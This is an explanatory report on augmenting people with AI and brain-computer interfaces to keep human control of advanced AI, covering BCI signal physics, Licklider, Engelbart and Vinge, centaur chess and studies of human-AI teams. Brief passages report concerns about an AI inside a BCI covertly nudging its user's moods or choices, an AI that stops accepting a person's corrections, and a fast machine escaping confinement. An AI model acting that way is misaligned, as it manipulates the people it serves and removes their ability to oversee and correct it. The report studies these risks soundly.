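# Augmenting people with AI and brain-computer interfaces to keep humans in control of advanced AI

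## What it would mean to augment people rather than build autonomous minds

Intelligence amplification means increasing people's intellectual abilities, through tools or through changes to the brain. Writers on AI usually contrast it with building separate machine minds, especially autonomous superintelligence, which is an AI system that far exceeds humans in most intellectual work and pursues goals without human direction. Some of them think amplification is the safer way to reach very high intelligence. They argue that a superintelligent machine is dangerous because it is so much more capable than the people who want to direct it. In their view, if people become more capable along with their machines, this gap need not arise, and no separate system need surpass them.

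Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes one version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He fears that even a stable world of many superintelligent AIs would leave humans as pets, and would rather see tools that enhance human thinking than tools that replace it. These would begin with ordinary software in which a person and an AI revise a picture together, and move on to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record brain activity, stimulate the brain, or both, and exchange signals with a computer. He argues that when people give feedback at every step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted.

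Most technical work on AI safety tries to secure alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Advocates of augmentation tend to reply that alignment would not be enough. The forum post *We have to Upgrade* warns that obedient AI would give cruel people far more leverage, and argues that there is no good outcome unless humans become superintelligent themselves. The plainest objection to augmentation is that it would develop too slowly. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports augmentation but answers its title question with a flat no, arguing that the technology is in its infancy and much more constrained than AI.

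### Control by one person and control by a public

Human control means people's lasting ability to understand, direct and stop what AI systems do. "People" can mean either the person supervising the systems or the wider public. For example, an engineer at a city water company might supervise five AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little prompting. They schedule repairs, order parts, rewrite pump software, answer customers and monitor the budget. The engineer has control if she can understand, direct and stop what the agents do. The city has control if its residents can do the same with the company and its engineer through a council, a regulator or a court.

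A proposal can secure one of these kinds of control and lose the other. An implant that let the engineer follow all five agents at once would give her more control but might leave the city with less, since an inspector would have to review decisions made partly inside the engineer's head. Conversely, a regulator might license every implant and audit every software update while the wearer had no idea why her device inclined her towards one supplier. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states bluntly that you do not control an AI if some random user does. Buterin found a similar unease in nine polls of his Twitter followers. In all nine, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI for everyone to a monopoly by any single group. The polls were small and self-selected, so they are weak evidence about the wider public.

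### What an electrode records

The human brain has more than eighty billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. A neuron fires when its inputs push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. The voltage rises and falls back within about two milliseconds, and this change, called an action potential or spike, travels along the cell. Inside the cell, a spike measures tens of millivolts. A fine electrode just outside picks up only tens to hundreds of microvolts, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*.

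Scalp recording, or electroencephalography (EEG), cannot detect single spikes. It detects only the summed activity of large numbers of neurons, and spikes are so brief that those of neighbouring cells rarely coincide. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains that the signal comes instead from the slower voltage changes, lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds, that neurons undergo when they receive input from other cells. Many cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, lie parallel to one another, so their small electric fields add up. The skull and scalp then weaken and blur the combined signal, which *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* lists among the reasons for putting electrodes inside the head.

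BCI designers therefore have to weigh better signals against more invasive surgery. The resolution figures in the comparison below come from *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* (Feldman, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) and a 2026 review, *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*.

| Type of device | Where the electrodes sit | What they record | Resolution | Burden on the user |
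|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp (EEG) | On the skin, in a cap | Summed activity of very many neurons | About 10 mm and 50 ms | No surgery; daily set-up and a noisy signal |
| Blood-vessel | In a vein beside the cortex | Summed activity of nearby neurons, through the vessel wall | Electrodes about 3 mm apart | A catheter through the neck; interference from the heartbeat |
| Brain-surface (ECoG) | On the brain or its outer covering | Summed activity, sharper than at the scalp | Millimetres and milliseconds | An opening in the skull |
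| Penetrating | In the cortex itself | Spikes of single neurons, and summed activity | 0.01 to 0.1 mm, under 1 ms | An opening in the skull and the brain's covering; some risk of infection and tissue damage |

The Stentrode, made by the American company Synchron, is the blood-vessel device that has advanced furthest in human testing. It is a metal mesh tube with 16 electrodes. Surgeons pass it up the jugular vein into a large vein at the top of the brain, between the two motor cortices, where it expands against the vessel wall. A lead runs down to a transmitter in the chest. Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Synchron, note in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* that only penetrating arrays can detect individual neurons, and that BCIs built on spikes usually need frequent recalibration because the signals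 drift. Few people have had an implant of any type. Feldman and colleagues report 67 trial participants worldwide as of 2024.

A brain-computer interface can record neurons in fine detail and still cover very little of the brain. A commenter on the forum post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* imagined a device that records 100,000 neurons within one cubic millimetre and misses everything else. Such a device might work very well for moving a cursor, but an engineer's judgement of whether an AI agent's repair plan is sensible probably draws on many brain regions at once.

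### Why writing is harder than reading

Reading is recording and interpreting neural activity, and writing is changing it by stimulation. Reading depends on a decoder, the model that turns recorded activity into a command, a word or an estimate of a mental state. Rao (2018), in *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain*, describes the usual decoder for steering a cursor or a robotic hand through penetrating electrodes, the Kalman filter. It rests on two linear equations:

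yₜ = B xₜ + mₜ

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + nₜ

The vector xₜ is the movement at time t, typically the hand's position, velocity and acceleration. The vector yₜ is the neural activity the electrodes measure then, and mₜ and nₜ are random noise. The matrix B describes how neural activity depends on movement, and the matrix A describes how one moment's movement leads to the next. Training the decoder means estimating these quantities from examples in which the team knows both the movement and the activity. In use, the filter predicts the next movement from the last one, compares the activity this prediction implies with the measured activity, and uses the difference to correct its prediction.

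A paralysed person cannot make movements to use as training examples, so researchers use substitutes. In one experiment that Rao describes, Flesher and colleagues trained a linear decoder for a paralysed patient in two rounds. The patient first watched a robotic hand pinch, scoop and grasp while the team recorded activity in the patient's motor cortex. Then the patient steered the hand with help from a computer while the team tuned the decoder's weights.

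Speech decoders use neural networks in place of the linear equations. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) describes how a network converts spike counts into probabilities for phonemes, the sound units of speech, and a language model then produces sentences from them. Each sentence therefore comes partly from the person and partly from the language model. This is an example of shared autonomy, in which a user and an AI share control of an action. The essay stresses that such systems read motor areas, where the brain is already issuing a command to the muscles, and do not read private thought.

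Researchers can't train a device to write to the brain from examples, as they can train one to read from it. They would have to know in advance which pattern of pulses produces the intended movement, and Rao points out that no such set of target patterns exists. They can still convey simple signals. Flesher's team gave the patient a sense of grip by stimulating through electrodes that had earlier produced a feeling in the matching finger, and strengthening the pulses as the torque in the robot's fingers rose.

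Rao proposes two neural networks for richer messages. The first, an emulator, learns from many trials which behaviour follows a given stimulation. The second turns brain activity into stimulation. When the resulting movement misses its target, training sends the error back through the emulator, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts only the second network. This is one design for an AI co-processor, which is an AI model coupled to a brain. The model takes in neural signals and returns stimulation or actions that serve the person's goal.

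Two practical problems remain. Each stimulation pulse obscures the recording for 5 to 10 milliseconds, so one team working with monkeys alternated 50 milliseconds of recording with 50 of stimulation. The brain also changes in response to stimulation, so a pattern that worked last month may not work now. *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) examined this problem of the brain and device adapting to each other, but only in computer simulations.

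### Tools, interfaces and linked brains

Augmentation doesn't have to involve a brain-computer interface. The water engineer might have a clear display of what her agents are doing, another AI that checks their logs, and two colleagues to argue with. The important ability is then human-AI collective intelligence, which is how well a group of people and AI systems can solve problems together. Buterin mentions a design along these lines, the Open Agency Architecture, which separates an AI's planning, execution and interpretation of the world, with human feedback between the parts.

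An interface to one brain might also carry the engineer's intentions to the agents faster than she can type, or deliver an alarm as a sensation she cannot overlook.

The most radical proposals join several brains. Rao describes an experiment in which signals from one rat's motor cortex guided another rat's choice between two levers. In the human version, a person who could see but not act sent an intention to a person who could act but not see, through scalp recording and magnetic stimulation. The tasks were simple, such as a video game and twenty questions. A shared memory network would be far more ambitious. It would be a store or link through which several people, with or without AI, use the same memories or knowledge.

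These degrees differ in how easily a person can back out. The engineer can close her laptop. Removing an implant may require another operation, and if she had come to rely on memories pooled with her colleagues, it is hard to say what leaving would involve. Buterin accepts that irreversibility is one reason people worry about the later stages.

### Enhancement, merging and aid to alignment

*Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* sorts the possible uses of BCIs into enhancement, merging and alignment aid, adapting a scheme from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. The example of the engineer and her five agents shows how much these uses differ. The example is imaginary, but *AI as IA* (2025) lists a similar military use, controlling drone swarms by thought, among the applications of BCIs.

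Enhancement improves the engineer's own thinking. With a better memory or steadier attention, she could read more of the agents' logs and might notice that the purchasing agent is ordering parts for a pump that the repair agent plans to scrap. The agents don't change, and she clearly remains the one who decides. But the gain may be limited. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) argues that decisions made through a brain-machine interface are still limited by the brain's own capacity, though the argument is a theoretical model with no data behind it.

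A merge is a coupling of person and AI so close that its advocates count the two as one agent. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, thinks the obstacle to a merge is the information rate, the number of bits per second that pass through a channel such as a hand on a keyboard or an implant. Investors have funded the idea. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported on Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presented brain-computer interfaces as a more direct way for people to express intent.

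If the engineer merged with AI, a co-processor would deliver the agents' reports to her brain as stimulation and read her intentions from her neural signals. Buterin expects such a link to cut the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. At that speed it becomes hard to tell whether she approved an order or merely failed to object. *On Controllability of AI* argues that the human would become a bottleneck, because the AI improves and the brain does not. A company would then have a motive to bypass her. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns that an AI inside a BCI, pursuing a goal such as speed, might learn to nudge its user's moods or choices without her noticing. The engineer would then feel in charge of the five agents while having less control over them than she would with a keyboard.

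Alignment aid only requires reading brain signals, and a headband might be enough. At present the engineer can approve or reject what an agent proposes. A recording of her brain activity as she reads the proposal might also show signs of doubt or surprise, which developers could use to train the agents. They would first need a model that links her brain signals to her feelings, perhaps calibrated against her own reports. They could then train the agents on the model's output together with her decision. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) examines a broader version of this idea, in which brain data help train AI systems on the process of human thought as well as its results.

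It is unclear how much this would add. The forum post raises the question of whether brain signals would work better than asking people for a rating from one to ten. A commenter there argued that, under some current designs, an AI that can predict a person accurately enough stops accepting her corrections. The engineer's recordings would also be neural data, meaning recordings of nervous-system activity and what others infer from them, and the water company might want to keep them after she had left. Whether the company could keep them would depend on neurorights, the proposed or enacted legal protections for mental privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought against neurotechnology.

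## Intelligence amplification as an alternative to machine intelligence, 1960 to 1993

Around 1960, most people who used a computer handed in a finished program and collected a printout later. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) imagined a commander directing a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, and he receives twenty feet of paper covered in numbers after the battle is over. Licklider wanted people and computers to work on a problem together while the person was still finding out what the problem was. He borrowed the word symbiosis from biology, where it means a close association of two unlike organisms, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

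He wrote that older machines had extended a person's arm or eye, with the operator supplying all the direction. In some large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s, he saw operators who were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. Engineers had set out to automate everything and had kept people mainly for the jobs they could not feasibly automate. This is an early version of the distinction between amplifying people and replacing them. It also implies that the presence of a human operator is little evidence that people are in control, since the half-automated systems had operators too.

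### A log of one researcher's thinking time

Licklider's evidence that computers could help was a record of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to note what he did during the hours he regarded as working time. Keeping the record soon became his main activity, so he settled for less detail. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, to decide or to learn something he needed to know. For example, he once compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take.

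A rough log by one man is weak evidence, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. If the log is accurate, though, a computer that did the preparatory 85 per cent instantly would let him get through at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as much work, because the other 15 per cent would take as long as before. Any larger gain would require the computer to take over some of the thinking and deciding.

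Licklider proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and plot graphs. They could also make simple evaluations of a proposed course of action where there was a basis for formal statistical analysis. He qualified the part about goals, saying that people would set them "at least in the early years".

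Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought those years would be the most creative in history. He argued that symbiosis would work much better than a person alone, but did not claim that it would be safer than machine intelligence.

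### Using better tools to make better tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from a similar concern with effectiveness. He thought that humanity's problems were becoming complex faster than people's means of handling them improved. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that any educated person is already heavily augmented, by four means:

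- artefacts, from pencils to computers;
- language, including the concepts and symbols a person thinks with;
- methodology, the procedures a person uses to organise work on a problem;
- training in using the other three.

He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. He wanted researchers to redesign this system as a unit, because a change in one part alters what is worth doing in the others. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies passages from old drafts. A writer who can copy quickly can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. Keeping files of reusable material also becomes practical, and these files let the writer manage more complicated procedures.

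Engelbart's group also tested a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick, and found that writing became slower, larger and less precise. The experiment showed only the effect on handwriting, but Engelbart conjectured that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and written fewer long arguments, and that its language and habits of thought would have differed as a result.

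He took the term "intelligence amplification" from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, after first rejecting it. He stressed that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of person and tools, and that the term implied no increase in anyone's native intelligence.

The most ambitious part of Engelbart's argument describes a feedback cycle. When people can easily rearrange text, lists and diagrams, they can develop better concepts. These improve their understanding, which lets them organise more powerful procedures for handling such material, and the cycle starts again. He complained that most people pictured only a single pass through it. His research strategy was to take the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones, so he recommended that the first prototype help computer programmers.

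He gave a reason to expect feedback but no estimate of its strength, and the size of the eventual gain depends on that. Suppose a first improvement is worth *g*, and each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large. When *r* is less than one, the total is

g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

If *r* is one half, each gain is half the previous one, so a first gain of 10 per cent leads to a total that levels off at 20 per cent, assuming the gains add up. If *r* is one or more, the total has no limit. Engelbart hoped for an improvement comparable to that in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. But every pass through his cycle requires a person to learn a new way of working, and the person's native ability stays the same. A similar cycle without a person might run much faster.

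### An easier road to superhuman intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working after it.

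In 1993, Vernor Vinge described several routes to superhuman intelligence and thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier one than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on an existing mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then making a machine that reproduces all of it.

The argument assumes that engineers must understand the mind before they can build an intelligent machine. Today's developers have trained large neural networks on data without that understanding. The argument is also stronger for external tools than for implants. Vinge wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He was much more cautious about brain links. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help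 stroke patients and might not require precise placement of electrodes. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes accurately. Adding such a link without giving up an existing sense would be even harder. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the electrodes, but did not expect early success.

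Most of the projects he listed needed no surgery. He wanted teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, an idea later known as centaur chess. He proposed displays that would let a person's intuition guide a computer through difficult search problems, and art software that combined a machine's graphics with a person's taste. He criticised decision-support programs for behaving like oracles, and wanted users to guide them as much as get information from them. Office networks could help a group to concentrate on a problem and separate its members' expertise from their egos. He thought the internet, as a combination of people and machines, was progressing fastest and might reach the singularity first.

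Vinge was the only one of the three to look for a safety advantage in amplification. He had hoped to find clearly safer approaches, but in the end he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might provide more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took this seriously because evolution has disposed humans to treat competition as deadly. He suggested that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one that grew from a human being. He offered no evidence for this, and his own argument that competition favours the most capable machines gives some reason to doubt it. He also warned that if people used his group software in politics, it would simply enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

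Twelve years later, in his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he still listed amplification among several possible paths and still asked how to make the bad outcomes less likely.

### Directing a tool that does most of the thinking

Amplification keeps people in control only if they still direct their tools when the tools do most of the thinking. There are good reasons to think this could happen. Engelbart imagined an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect could not easily have done the calculation, but he has no trouble deciding whether to move the window. Clients similarly direct architects without being able to design a building themselves. Judging a result is often far quicker than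 producing it. Licklider, for example, understood in seconds a comparison that had taken hours to prepare.

However, he had prepared that comparison himself. He had chosen the common measure for the six experiments, so he knew what the choice might conceal. If a computer had chosen it, the figures would have been just as clear, but he would not have known what they might conceal. Engelbart was not worried about this problem. He expected the computer's internal records to be nearly incomprehensible to a person who inspected them directly, and thought this didn't matter if the display was consistent with how the user understood the information. That is reasonable for drawings, which the architect can compare with the hillside, but riskier when the system also recommends what to do. The water-company engineer, reading one agent's summary of the other four, would need a source of information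 that did not pass through the agents, such as a colleague standing beside the pump.

Directing is also hard to separate from the work. Engelbart listed policy maker, goal setter, supervisor and clerk among the roles a person plays in the system. He compared planning and supervision to layers of contractors above the production workers, which were necessary but used up limited talent, and he expected significant gains if computers made this part more efficient. But much of directing is planning and supervision. If a computer draws up the engineer's repair schedule, it partly determines which neighbourhoods wait for water. Licklider noted that a person and a computer might both recall relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest what the person already felt was right. He thought it would be difficult to separate their contributions in such cases. Disagreements are more informative.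 If the engineer sometimes rejects a recommendation for reasons of her own, and the agents then do what she says, that is some evidence that she is in charge.

Even an engineer who can reject recommendations may not have time to consider them. Licklider thought that a company president usually had time for briefings, whereas a military commander might have ten minutes for a critical decision. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its masters, so that a year of its thinking would take about half a minute of their time. He argued from this that people could not keep such a machine confined, but the same difference in speed would also make it hard for a person to supervise a fast machine partner. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it less capable than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals. Requiring a person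 to approve each step has the same disadvantage.

Vinge concluded that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Rabbits did not design humans or choose what humans would want, which weakens the comparison. Good himself had attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Whether a person can direct a much more capable partner therefore depends on the partner's goals as well as its abilities, so a machine partner still poses the alignment problem.

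Engelbart did not promise that the person would become more capable too, though advocates of amplification might argue that she will. *AI as IA* gives the example of a calculator, which gets its user the right answer by doing the reasoning for her and, on the usual view, does not change her mathematical ability. Better tools of this kind can help a person accomplish much more without making her any better at noticing when the tools are wrong. To narrow that gap, amplification would have to improve her own judgement, through training or changes to the brain.

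## Groups of people and AI systems: what experiments since 2005 show

Vinge had wanted teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, and by 2005 such teams were competing online for prize money in freestyle chess, where contestants may use computers, books, friends or any other help. A centaur is a person who plays with a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and picks moves. Engines can also play alone, so these tournaments give some idea of whether a centaur still plays better than an engine by itself.

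### Centaur chess

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament in June 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they had three ordinary computers and that some of the grandmasters they competed against were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated that far below an opponent would be expected to score about 0.3 per cent of the points in games without computers.

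They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose three or fewer candidate moves, based on experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each man examined different lines, and they then compared the promising ones on two engines they knew well. In the third game of the final, they steered a grandmaster into an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of computer games. Later in that game, they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first because another fitted their plan better. Engines alone did less well that year. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed the only engine that had got that far without human help.

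The advantage soon narrowed. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that an engine running on 32 processors came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, in June 2007. Five of the ten qualifiers were engines playing alone, no grandmaster qualified, and the ZackS entry finished 54th. A centaur still won the final. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

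Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use engines, shows the same decline in what a person can add. An early world champion finished with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he describes older games that he won by finding moves the engines of the time had missed, and says that engines built on neural networks have made this very difficult. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by late 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws. People may still contribute something, since both sides have a person and an engine, but what one player contributes is now rarely enough to beat another.

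*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and engine chess. Once engines were allowed, skill at choosing, tuning and working with them predicted good results, and skill at ordinary chess no longer did. In some cases, being good at ordinary chess predicted worse results. This casts doubt on the hope that expertise in a field will be enough to supervise AI. The water-company engineer may know a great deal about pumps and still be poor at judging when her agents are wrong about them.

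A much weaker partner can still contribute to a team if someone knows when to follow it. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes simulated teams made of Leela, a superhuman chess engine, and Maia, a program trained to play as people do. In principle, a team that knew when to follow each partner could gain a lot. A chess expert could identify only a small part of those moments, and adding more expertise soon stopped helping.

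### Better than the person alone, worse than the AI alone

Many experiments on people and AI measure only whether the AI helps the person. Anyone deciding whether to keep a person involved also needs to know how well the AI performs alone. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons.

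These comparisons use Hedges' *g*, which puts different tasks on one scale by dividing the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the AI usually helped the person, but on average the better of the two would have done better still working alone.

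The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, combinations gained 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Relative ability mattered more. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

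Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which people worked with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

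### When overruling an AI helps

Suppose the water engineer and one of her agents each judge whether a pump will fail this month. The agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the engineer 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. Because the question has only two answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The agent alone is right in 27 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.3) and the engineer alone in 7 per cent (0.7 × 0.1), so they disagree in 34 per cent of cases.

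If she always defers, the pair is right 90 per cent of the time. Let *h* be the chance that she overrules the agent when she is right, and *f* the chance that she overrules it when the agent is right. The pair's accuracy is then

0.90 + 0.07*h* − 0.27*f*

Overruling helps only if *h* is more than about 3.9 times *f* (0.27 / 0.07). If she overrules the agent half the time when she is right and a tenth of the time when she is wrong, *h* is five times *f*, and accuracy rises slightly, to 90.8 per cent.

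If the agent's accuracy improves to 99 per cent and she keeps the same habits, her checking lowers accuracy to about 96.4 per cent. She still catches half of the agent's mistakes that she can see, but there are now very few of them, and she rejects good answers as often as before.

| AI is right | Person is right | They disagree and the AI is right | They disagree and the person is right | *h* must exceed *f* by a factor of |
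|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 27% | 7% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 70% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 70% | 29.7% | 0.7% | 42 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.9% | 11 |

The last row shows why making the person more capable would help. An engineer who is right 90 per cent of the time needs a factor of 11 rather than 42. But even if she settled every disagreement correctly, she would add less than one percentage point to what the agent achieves alone.

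The same arithmetic applies to the hotel and bird experiments, assuming that errors were independent and that people kept any answer the AI agreed with. To beat the AI on hotel reviews, participants had to be 2.2 times as likely to overrule it when they were right as when they were wrong, but their score implies a factor of 1.7 at most. To beat their own 81 per cent on the birds, people had to be 1.6 times as likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong as in the opposite case, and their score implies a factor of at least 4.5. This supports the suspicion that the bird classifiers' confidence was a better indicator of whether they were right.

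Real errors are probably not independent, because the same case can mislead both the engineer and the agent. If she and the 90 per cent agent were both wrong in 6 per cent of cases instead of 3, the factor she needs would rise from 3.9 to 6. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the agent's mistakes that she could catch were ten times as harmful as her own false alarms, the factor needed at 99 per cent would fall from 42 to about 4. An engineer who makes routine decisions slightly worse might still be worth having if she can recognise a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues make the related point that the comparison with the person alone is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values.

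### Stronger models and trials at work

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis did not generate text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using almost entirely new experiments from 420 papers as of October 2026. Combinations again scored higher than people alone (by 0.53) and lower than the better of the person and the AI (by 0.35). The loss relative to the better of the two looks bigger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are removed. There is therefore little evidence that combinations have become worse, and none that better models have turned the average loss into a gain.

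The estimate of the loss is much less certain than the estimate of the help, because only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared the combination with unaided people. The team also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked 30 papers itself at each stage. A separate AI auditor found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked, which is reassuring, but the audit was not independent. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, it probably contains few experiments with the most capable models of 2026.

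Its most useful lead is that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance. The newer association is stronger, but it was one of many tested without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, the engineer should take the parts of the job that she does best, such as talking to a hospital about when its water can be shut off, rather than re-judge every forecast that her agents make.

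In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced ideas as good as those from pairs without it. Without AI, technical and commercial staff tended to propose different kinds of ideas, and AI largely removed that difference. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had people make advertisements with either a human partner or an AI agent. Human-AI pairs wrote better copy, while human pairs made better images.

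These results are encouraging for anyone who wants people to produce more. They are weaker evidence about whether people remain necessary, because the Procter & Gamble experiment had no group in which the AI worked alone. A manager who learns that one employee with AI does as well as two without it might keep both and expect better ideas, or might let one go.

### Groups with several people in them

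A group can also perform better or worse than its members for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported two studies of 699 people, who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first study a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores. The team called this factor collective intelligence, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in individual intelligence tests. It was only weakly related to members' average or highest intelligence. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading other people's feelings, when they shared the talking more equally, and when more of them were women.

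Other researchers disputed this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed existing data in 2017 and doubted that one general factor described the data well. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies of 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women did not have the predicted effects. In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people. They found support for the factor and concluded that how a group worked together predicted its score on that factor better than its members' skill did.

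This disagreement affects which kinds of augmentation are worth pursuing. If process matters most, easy changes to how people confer could raise a group's ability, and AI could help by summarising arguments or drawing out quiet members. If individual ability matters most, such changes will not help much, and there is more reason to improve the members' own abilities. Both probably matter, in proportions that depend on the task. The studies that established the factor tested groups of people without AI members.

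Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, offer a way to describe groups that do include AI. They treat the group as a network in which each person or AI system is a node, and the same nodes are connected in three layers:

- the physical layer, where people and machines act on each other and on things;
- the information layer, where they exchange messages;
- the cognition layer, where they remember, interpret and decide.

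A change in one layer can cause changes in another. For example, the engineer's repair agent reports that a valve is closed (information). She goes to the valve, finds it open (physical), and trusts the agent's other reports less (cognition). An observer can log the message and film the visit, but can only infer the change in her trust. Without direct brain-to-brain links, people can influence one another's thinking only through what they say and do.

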